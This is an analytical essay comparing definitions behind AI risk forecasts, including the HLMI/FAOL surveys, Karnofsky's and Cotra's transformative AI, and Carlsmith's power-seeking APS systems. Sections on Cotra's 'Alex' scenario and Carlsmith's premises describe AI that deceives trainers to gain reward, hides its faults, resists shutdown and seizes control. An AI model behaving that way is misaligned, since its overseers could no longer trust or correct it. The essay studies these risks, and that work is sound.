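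These surveys kept the name HLMI but used a stricter definition, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. A separate 2019 survey, published by Zhang and colleagues as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a definition between the two in strictness. It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

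Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL is reached when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than human workers. Like the HLMI question, this one was about feasibility, not adoption.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
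| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In 2023, researchers forecast a 50% chance of machines doing every task 69 years earlier than a 50% chance of machines doing every job. The gap was over 60 years in all three surveys.

These dates come from an averaged forecast, though they are often called medians. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

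The gap between HLMI and FAOL is just as clear in the raw answers to the 2023 survey, which *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of arrival gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those asked for the probability of arrival within 20 years gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

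### Why the two dates are so far apart

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, since a job is a set of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others. HLMI should therefore arrive at about the same time as FAOL or later, because some tasks aren't part of any job. The researchers reversed this order, forecasting HLMI several decades before FAOL.

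Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, and 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, so no individual had to contradict himself to produce this result. Random assignment also means that the gap must have come from something about the questions, not from one question attracting more optimistic researchers.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they offer several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume no major disruption to science, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not much. The mean probability of arrival within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the two were the same event, fear of disruption could explain the whole gap only if respondents saw at least a 65% chance of a disruption big enough to derail AI within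 20 years.

A more plausible explanation is the set of questions that came before the FAOL question. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. If so, the FAOL answers might be the more careful ones, though it's also possible that the exercise made people dwell on obstacles and forget how fast AI was improving.

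Respondents may also have read the definitions differently from how Grace and colleagues intended. "Occupation" might bring physical work to mind more than "task" does. Some may also have estimated when the machines would be adopted instead of when they would be feasible, which would make their FAOL forecasts later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz was baffled by the forecast if taken literally, and asked whether researchers really expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then "sit on that for several generations".

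AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes three approaches to estimating when human-level AI will arrive, which the researchers used to reduce noise from framing effects they couldn't identify in advance. In the third, respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own subfield had covered since they joined it, and the researchers extrapolated from the answers. Grace and colleagues report that the median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This gives some support to the earlier date, but the projection concerns single subfields, and the last subfield to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

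### The effect on a risk chain

Suppose someone estimates the risk with a chain of steps that has a deadline of 2051, and gives the later steps a combined probability of 10%. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI has slightly more than a 50% chance of arriving by then, so the risk is about 5%. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the averaged forecast, FAOL has a 20% chance by the same year, so changing the wording from HLMI to FAOL lowers the risk to 2%.

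HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same machines, so there is little reason to think that one kind is more dangerous than the other. If FAOL required a more capable system, higher probabilities at the later steps could make up for its lower probability at the timeline step. Without that difference in capability, the lower probability at the timeline step reduces the total by the same proportion.

New evidence has usually moved these forecasts less than the choice between asking about HLMI and asking about FAOL. In the six years between the first two surveys, the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060. Rewording can't explain why this change was so small, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that almost all the questions were the same as in 2016. The HLMI date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launches of ChatGPT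 and GPT-4. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier after ChatGPT, which is still less than the 69 years between the FAOL and HLMI dates in a single survey.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues weight the two forms equally, so the 2047 date combines two quite different estimates.

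Adamczewski argues for also treating HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pooling them. With his other adjustments, this puts the 50% date at 2073. He worries that people will otherwise pick whichever result suits them, and he has some evidence that they already favour HLMI. Of 20 articles he looked at that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only HLMI.

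Pooling removes the temptation to choose between the dates, but the resulting date is hard to interpret. If many people misread FAOL as a question about adoption, including their answers makes the feasibility forecast less accurate. For a risk chain, it seems better to run the calculation with each date and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### Risk with and without the assumption of HLMI

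The surveys also cover the step from HLMI to far more capable AI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within 2 years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would follow within 30. These figures are close to Müller and Bostrom's 10% and 75%, even though Grace and colleagues start from a much more capable machine.

Respondents were not asked how likely HLMI was to be misaligned. The closest question was about traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043. Of the eleven traits, "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent rated below an even chance.

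Four questions in the 2023 survey asked about catastrophe, and only one of them told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Assumes HLMI | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad, for example human extinction | Yes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
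| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | No | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | No | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Almost everyone answered the HLMI question and one of the other three, chosen at random. The first row is a conditional probability, so a risk chain would multiply it by the chance that HLMI arrives. The other rows are total probabilities that already include the possibility that HLMI never arrives and the residual risk from weaker AI, so multiplying them by that chance would be a mistake.

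A respondent who thinks that HLMI makes an AI catastrophe more likely can't consistently give a total risk higher than her risk given HLMI. If all respondents thought this, the average total would be at most 9%, but it was 16.2%. Taken at face value, the answers imply that some researchers consider a future without HLMI more dangerous than one with it.

The form of the questions is a more likely cause. In the HLMI question, people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they may have given the worst one less than they would if asked about it alone. The outcomes also differ. The HLMI question gives extinction as its only example of the worst outcome, so a person might not think of permanent disempowerment.

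The third row has a similar problem. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet both its median and its mean were higher. Describing a specific cause seems to have made the outcome feel more probable to respondents.

The conditional figure also changes with who is asked and how. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 2%. Their weaker definition of HLMI might account for some of the difference, but their survey also had different respondents and took place four years earlier.

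### A risk model that opens with HLMI

In a chain, the arrival of HLMI can affect the total in only one place. Clarke, Cottier, Englander and colleagues built a more elaborate model in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, whose summary report appeared in 2022. They mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate about catastrophic risk from AI as a network, using software that lets users enter probabilities and see the results. The report mainly covers the network's structure, and experts would still need to supply many of the numbers.

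Their HLMI is a machine, or a group of machines, that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do, or can quickly learn to do it. This definition leaves out physical labour, so neither of the survey dates, 2047 and 2116, fits it exactly.

The model starts with general beliefs about intelligence, such as beliefs about how hard it is to improve and what can be inferred about AI from human evolution. These feed into a section on the routes to HLMI, which include scaling up current methods and emulating a brain. That section covers when HLMI arrives and what kind of system it is, and later parts of the model use both.

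In the model, the kind of system affects takeoff, including whether HLMI leads to an intelligence explosion and whether capability ends up in one system or is spread across many. It also matters for mesa-optimization, in which a trained system carries out its own search for ways to achieve a goal, which may not be the goal its developers were training it for. This problem arises mainly if HLMI comes from machine learning. The date HLMI arrives matters for safety research because a technique has to be ready before developers need it. All of these are inputs to the final part of the model, on how people might lose control, either suddenly to a system with a decisive strategic advantage or gradually to many systems.

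A later date for HLMI therefore reduces the chance of arrival by a deadline and also leaves more time for safety work, which could lower the risk after arrival. Someone who replaces 2047 with 2116 in a simple chain and leaves the other probabilities unchanged misses this second effect. The timeline and the bridge also both depend on the beliefs at the start of the model. A person who thinks that intelligence is easy to improve should expect HLMI sooner and a faster takeoff after it, so the timeline and the bridge should usually change together.

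### Whether inconsistent answers are any use

A critic could say that all this disqualifies the surveys, because a researcher whose forecast depends on whether the question mentions tasks or jobs has no settled forecast, and averaging thousands of such answers doesn't create one. Grace and colleagues concede much of this, writing that sensitivity to seemingly unimportant changes in wording suggests that even the aggregate answers are "not an accurate guide".

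They also cite a much more extreme case from Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If AI researchers respond similarly, a median of 5% might reflect little more than the smallest number that feels natural to give.

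AI Impacts doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a tiny probability. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or more, which is harder to dismiss as a clumsy way of writing "tiny". Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest, though their numbers should be lower if reflection corrected the error. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject.

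The better defence of the surveys is that they put limits on estimates of what researchers believe. Across four questions and thousands of people, the median probability of something like extinction never fell below 5%. It was also 5% among those who had given the social effects of such machines little or no thought, so the figure can't have come from an influx of respondents who were already worried. These results are enough to refute the claim that people who work in AI see no serious danger in it.

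The limits are much looser for the timeline step. The averaged forecast gives at least a 10% chance by 2037 under either wording, so the answers seem to support an argument that needs only a real possibility of human-level AI within a couple of decades. But the median respondent to the FAOL question gave just 2% for the next 20 years, and a minority with high probabilities pulled the average up. The HLMI answers support an argument that needs human-level AI to be more likely than not by mid-century, but the FAOL answers do not.

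What happens may also fall outside the range of expert opinion. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years and without further human input. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a different survey, from 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

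Grace and colleagues also found wide disagreement on many of their questions, and they point out that this limits how many respondents can be close to the truth. It is therefore hard to treat 2047 as a cautious estimate just because thousands of experts contributed to it. An existential risk argument can cite these surveys to show that informed people consider its first step a real possibility, but the probability of that step needs better support than the average of their answers.

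## Transformative AI in the work of Karnofsky and Cotra

Holden Karnofsky defines transformative AI (TAI) by how much it changes the world, whereas the survey definitions describe work that machines can do. He had a practical reason for choosing this definition, because in 2016 he was helping to decide how much of Open Philanthropy's money should go to risks from advanced AI. He suggested asking of any cause whether a development in that area could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought the answer was no for most causes, but that AI might compare with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

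Karnofsky preferred a broader term than AGI because a system with only a few transformative abilities might pose different risks from a superintelligence, and those risks would still deserve attention. His timeline also depended on there being many paths to transformative AI, some of which wouldn't require copying most of what a brain does. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

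Karnofsky's short definition leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a longer one that AI can satisfy in any of three ways. The first is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of the required size. The second is AI that can do the jobs that made up most full-time work, or over half of all wages, in 2016, for about what it costs to employ people. The third is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that itself becomes the main driver of the transition. Only the second can be checked without waiting to see whether a transition follows.

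People also call much smaller changes "transformative". Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant changes of "extremely large magnitude", well beyond what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides the concept into three levels.

| Level | Change the AI could bring about | Historical comparison |
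|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative AI | Also extreme enough to radically alter measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

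By "practically irreversible" they meant that no motivated group could undo the change with the will, knowledge and resources available. Karnofsky's TAI corresponds to their third level. A forecast of "transformative AI" in their middle sense is a forecast of something more like electricity, so it would be a mistake to combine it with later steps of an argument that assume the larger change. They also cautioned that AI might reach the third level without visibly passing through the first two, which would give people less warning.

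### A process for automating science

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (August 2021), Karnofsky singled out one kind of AI that he thought could have an effect this large. He called it PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It may be a single system or a collection of systems. For example, some AIs might write papers while others check them and "manager" AIs allocate the work.

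Karnofsky wanted to drop the "unnecessary baggage" of the debate about AGI, since something narrower would be enough for his argument. New ideas come from human minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. If AI systems could do all the work of coming up with new ideas, including finding cheaper ways to make more AI systems, those ideas would lead to more AI researchers, who would produce still more ideas. Karnofsky thought this could cause explosive progress even if the systems were no better at research than people, because anyone with enough computers could copy them.

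Karnofsky treated danger as a separate matter. PASTA systems might have objectives of their own, depending on how people trained them. A system rewarded whenever its work increased its electricity supply, for example, might start to pursue electricity for its own sake.

### From an effect to a date

Forecasting TAI requires something more measurable than industrial revolutions, which offer no trend to extrapolate. Ajeya Cotra, then Karnofsky's colleague, proposed a method in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said she took "transformative" to mean making economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is about 32% growth a year instead of 2.8%.

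Cotra then defined a "transformative model" as a single trained model that would have this transformative effect on today's world if people ran many copies of it. She reasoned that a virtual worker able to do what a person can do remotely, at a similar speed and cost, would be sufficient, and that something a little less capable might be too.

Cotra estimated the model's size from the computing power of the human brain. Her colleague Carlsmith had put this at very roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, assuming that each of the brain's connections fires about once a second and does one to ten operations each time. Cotra thought a transformative model might need only about a tenth of the brain's power if engineers designed as well as evolution does. But human designs tend to be worse than natural ones, perhaps by a factor of 100, so her central guess was ten times the brain's power.

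Larger models need more training examples, and the compute needed for training also depends on how long each example takes. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. A language model gets feedback after each word, but a model learning the game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. If research skills need feedback over months, training takes far more compute than if they can be learned a word at a time.

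She was unsure which comparison with biology was right, so she used several and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists them:

| Anchor | What it takes as a guide to the training needed | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like model with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
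| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like model with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like model with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | n/a | 10% |

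In the last stage, Cotra estimated when someone could afford the training. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run would rise to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. The result was roughly an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

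These are probabilities that a transformative model will be affordable, which Cotra used as a proxy for the arrival of TAI. Cotra told Filan that TAI could arrive earlier or later than this proxy suggests. A set of specialised models might transform the world sooner, or a shortage of suitable training data might delay a model that companies could already pay for.

Cotra's economic definition of TAI plays little part in her calculation. Epoch AI observes that she would probably have used the same anchors if she had defined TAI somewhat differently. Davidson notes in a later Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds that the method can also be used to forecast AGI. Anyone who reads Cotra's 2050 date as a forecast of tenfold growth is therefore also assuming that a model about as capable as a remote worker would produce that growth.

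### How the forecast aged

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Part of the revision came from forecasting a less capable system, which was the first reason she gave. She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning, because that would speed up AI research and soon produce an AI scientist anyway. If the field needed ten more years of work to build such a scientist, a tenfold speed-up would cut the wait to one year.

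Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress needed a much larger correction. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing that progress would come from scaling up computation, and with roughly predicting the growth in spending. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 14, and 200% a year to a factor of 59,000.

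Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on a paper about image classification, and warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put updated measurements into it in 2025, it gave 2030.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. As the title suggests, the method was good for bounding timelines. It gave a reasoned case that TAI could arrive within a few decades, to people who thought the idea absurd. It was much worse as a source for the timeline step in a risk argument, because one badly chosen input shifted its estimate by around twenty years.

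### The steps after transformative AI

AI could transform the economy without having any goals or making any plans. An argument that starts with TAI therefore has to say where dangerous goals would come from, and Cotra did this in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. Her conclusion was that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

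- AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before the models could defeat humanity.
- Training one model on many kinds of task, with rewards based on human feedback and other measures of performance, is enough to produce an AI that can advance science by itself.
- Companies make sure their models behave well day to day, but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

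Alex needs several properties that are not in the definition of TAI. It has a broad understanding of the world and can make creative plans for long-term goals. Magma deliberately trains it for these abilities because they make it more useful. Alex also has what Cotra called situational awareness, meaning that it understands that it is a machine learning model, how its training works and how the people who judge it think. These properties are close to the planning and strategic awareness in Carlsmith's definition of an APS system.

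The argument then depends on the errors people make when they give rewards. Sometimes a lie or a flattering presentation gets a higher reward than honest work. A model that understands its situation can recognize these cases, and training reinforces it for exploiting them. It also learns to look safe, because people reward that too. Cotra called this playing the training game.

While people are in control, the damage is limited. After Magma deploys many copies of Alex, the copies advance technology so fast that people can no longer follow their work. Seizing control then becomes a better strategy for Alex than pleasing people, because it could permanently set its own rewards, if it wants reward, or gain the freedom and resources to pursue whatever else it wants. If people caught an early attempt and punished it, Cotra expected the punishment to teach Alex to be more patient.

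Her "more likely than not" is a probability given all three assumptions. She made the first and third as a starting point for discussion and said she was not claiming they were true. So it would be wrong to multiply a little over 50% by her 50% chance of TAI by 2050 and report a risk of about 25%. Someone who gave each assumption an even chance, given the earlier ones, would multiply by those chances too and get about 3%. They would then have to add the risk from other scenarios.

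The argument also covers only part of what counts as TAI. Karnofsky allowed PASTA to be a collection of systems, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought many separate AI services might together do most of the economy's work. None of those services would need Alex's broad understanding or long-term plans. Cotra set this possibility aside to keep the story simple, and thought her conclusion would mostly hold in messier scenarios. That may be right if companies find general agents more profitable than collections of tools. But the alignment step is conditional on TAI, so it has to average over both kinds of future. A sceptic can accept that TAI is close while expecting most of it to be tools.

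### Naming the result

Carlsmith objected to starting a risk argument from transformative AI because the term names a result instead of a cause. A hypothetical example illustrates the problem. Suppose that in 60 of 100 equally likely futures, people build AI that can do most jobs. In 20 of those 60, they adopt it and the economy booms. In 10, the AI permanently disempowers humanity before any boom. In the other 30, costs and regulation keep its effects small.

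By Karnofsky's short definition, TAI arrives in 30 of the 100 futures. These include the 10 that end in catastrophe, because disempowerment is also a transformation, so a third of the futures with TAI end in catastrophe. If the argument starts from an AI defined by its abilities, the system arrives in 60 futures and a sixth of them end in catastrophe. The total risk is 10% in both cases. The risk after arrival looks twice as high under Karnofsky's definition only because it excludes the futures in which people build the AI and not much happens.

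Cotra told Filan that the definition of transformative AI deliberately specified only impact, so that she and Karnofsky could say what they cared about without arguing over whether a machine could love. They were not mainly looking for the first premise of an argument. Cotra agreed that the definition was not concrete, and said that she and her colleagues used more specific pictures when they thought about strategy.

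A stronger reply is that an effect can define a capability. A mushroom is poisonous if it would make people ill, even if nobody eats it. Cotra's definition of TAI, as Kokotajlo quotes it, works the same way: software that causes a tenfold acceleration in growth "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise define each of their levels by AI's *potential* to cause change. On such a definition, all 60 futures in the example might count, and the first step no longer depends on what people or the AI go on to do.

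PASTA goes further because it is defined by the cause, the automation of research, and its consequences have to be argued for separately. Carlsmith's objection is therefore a good reason not to start an argument from Karnofsky's short definition, but it is much weaker against PASTA or Cotra's version. The drawback of Cotra's version is that nobody can directly observe whether an AI meets it. People would have to estimate how fast the economy would grow if everyone used the AI wherever it was profitable, and economists could disagree on that estimate even for the same AI.

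### Growth as a warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, objected to using economic growth at all. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that AI might take over before GDP accelerates. He thought the date that matters for planning is the one after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome, and that growth is a poor guide to it. He applied the same criticism to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's account of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

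The order he feared could come about if an AI was very good at hacking, persuasion or military planning, and so gained power without making food, housing or transport any cheaper. Carlsmith starts from abilities like these for a similar reason. In Cotra's story the transformation comes first, and Alex tries to take power once the world has changed too fast for people to follow. The two views differ, in effect, on whether an AI would need a transformed economy, with its new factories and weapons, before it could take power.

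One reader suggested in reply that it would be better to track GDP in the most technologically advanced countries than in the whole world, since growth would probably speed up there first. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a better measure but thought most of his points still applied. They do, because national GDP would also miss a takeover by hacking or persuasion.

Cotra assumes that AI is used everywhere it would be profitable, which addresses a different problem, slow adoption. Under that assumption, an AI that could transform the economy counts as TAI even while hospitals and planning offices still refuse to use it. But an AI that could seize power and couldn't multiply growth by ten, however widely people used it, still wouldn't count as TAI, so a risk chain that starts from Cotra's TAI leaves it in the residual.

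Regulation could also keep a very capable AI from showing up in economic statistics. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments might block AI innovation in sectors such as housing and medicine, so that very strong AI tools exist without making everybody rich.

### The threshold in late 2026

By the end of 2026, AI had come a long way towards PASTA in research ability. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI as evidence from that year, and in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests a model chose machine learning experiments more efficiently than the best human expert. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the year in January. Soon afterwards, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much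 too conservative". But PASTA has to do everything that speeds up science, including work with results that are slow to arrive and hard to check. Proofs are unusually easy to check, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about fields such as biology.

Economic growth, however, is nowhere near the 32% a year in Cotra's definition. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a large gap for one group of workers, but the title of their study begins "No Widespread Displacement". The commercial evidence that 80,000 Hours reviews is also mixed, with AI revenue growing very fast while AI still struggles to run a business.

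By Karnofsky's short definition, TAI has not arrived. How far off it is is harder to judge, because a technology can be ready for years before it affects economic output. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies such as electricity often raise productivity noticeably only after many complementary inventions, and that many economists thought AI was already in such a delay. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, but it is still some evidence, because companies that could profitably replace most of their researchers would have a strong incentive to start.

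Even an immediate jump to 32% growth would take time to recognise. After three months, output would be about 7% higher, which a statistician might at first attribute to a boom or an error in the data. Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution could take decades to settle. If Kokotajlo is right about the order of events, humans may lose control before growth confirms the first step of the chain.

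Kokotajlo's own group, AI Futures Project, forecasts a milestone that doesn't depend on economic growth. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The newer model does use economic data, treating AI companies' revenue as evidence of how capable their systems are.

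## APS systems in Carlsmith's report

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky and Cotra, but he wanted his argument to start from a possible cause of catastrophe, which the term "transformative AI" does not name. The failure that worried him most was an AI that seeks power. Such an AI might try to spread and outwit the people dealing with it, whereas radiation from a damaged nuclear plant can ruin a region but does neither. Carlsmith asked what properties a machine would need before its attempts to gain power were worth taking seriously, and settled on three: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

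### The three conditions

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as research, hacking or persuasion. It can be a collection of smaller systems, but it has to automate the tasks more or less fully. Software that makes a good chemist twice as productive doesn't qualify, because the chemist still does part of the work. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise and the tasks that bring power will change as technology does.

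Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's examples are human ones, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree. The planner's model represents how actions lead to outcomes, and the planner picks actions whose outcomes score well by its objectives. A system counts as a planner if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one, even if nobody finds an explicit list of goals inside it.

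A system can meet this fairly generous test without having long-term or constant goals, planning all the time, or being able to improve itself. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and some self-driving cars count as agentic planners, but thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, because it carries out long and flexible strategies without clearly representing their consequences. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it writes the plan to achieve some objective of its own.

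AlphaGo is not an APS system because it lacks strategic awareness. A strategically aware planner has a model of the world broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people, and AlphaGo models only the game of Go. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests that a system should be able to work out, about as well as a person could, what it would gain from extra computing power and what would happen if it tried to prevent its own shutdown. The system also has to use that knowledge in its own planning, so a chatbot that writes a good essay on AI takeover could still lack strategic awareness.

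### A necessary condition for danger

Carlsmith considered the more familiar concepts and rejected them. He found the meaning of "AGI" unclear, because some people use the term for human-level AI, others for an ability to learn as humans do, and others for "the big AI thing" that everyone else is talking about. The usual contrast with "narrow" AI also conflates how well a system can learn a task with how well it performs that task.

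The term "human-level AI" is also ambiguous. It could mean a machine that is generally as intelligent as a human, one that can do anything a given human can (whether an average human or the best one), or a level of automation close to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Carlsmith prefers the last meaning for anyone who wants a more precise threshold. But an argument that started there would leave out the danger from weaker systems.

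A capability threshold is necessary for danger if no system below it is dangerous, and sufficient if every system above it is. Carlsmith leaned towards a necessary threshold. He had not yet heard of one that was both necessary and sufficient, and he doubted that one exists.

Carlsmith's discussion of how an AI might gain power suggests why a capability threshold, however carefully worded, can't track danger exactly. The threshold describes only the AI system, but the danger also depends on its surroundings. What an AI can hack depends on the defences at the time. One able to take over most of the computers of 2021 might fail once other AIs have repaired the software. The danger also depends on how many copies the AI can run, how much of the economy is automated, and whether people have well-behaved AI systems to help them.

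### Six premises and a 5% risk

All six premises have a deadline of 2070. The last column multiplies Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities as the chain goes along.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
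| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in ways that do serious harm, say over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

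The third premise compares the difficulty of building a capable system that doesn't seek power in unintended ways with the difficulty of building one that does, but still looks good enough for somebody to deploy. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways in any situation. But people only need it to behave in the situations it actually meets, and they can restrict those situations, limit its abilities and monitor it. He was much less sure how difficult that would be. Somebody might deploy a flawed system because it hides its faults, or because a company wants the profits badly enough to take the risk.

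The trillion dollars in damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and hoped people would learn from them, though he was pessimistic about international coordination.

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. His low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also checked whether splitting the argument into six steps had lowered the total. A three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, again gave about 5%, but he doubted that this proved much because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

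In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to over 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Earlier timelines alone can't account for the change. If APS systems were certain to become feasible and the other five probabilities stayed the same, the total would be 7.9%, or just under 10% with the one or two percentage points he allowed for scenarios outside the premises. So he must also have become more worried about what happens once such systems are feasible, or about those other scenarios.

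Carlsmith's 2025 chapter in the Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism* keeps the structure of the argument, with the same six premises and the same 2070 deadline. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) takes its statement of the argument from that chapter.

### What the low threshold leaves for later

A lower threshold should make the timeline step more probable. In 2021, Carlsmith cited a survey in which AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 30% or 50% chance by 2066, depending on how the question was asked. His own estimate for APS systems, which need not be as capable, was higher, at 65% by 2070. But it was no higher than the figure he took from Cotra's model for transformative AI by the same year, so the lower threshold doesn't fully explain why his estimate was high.

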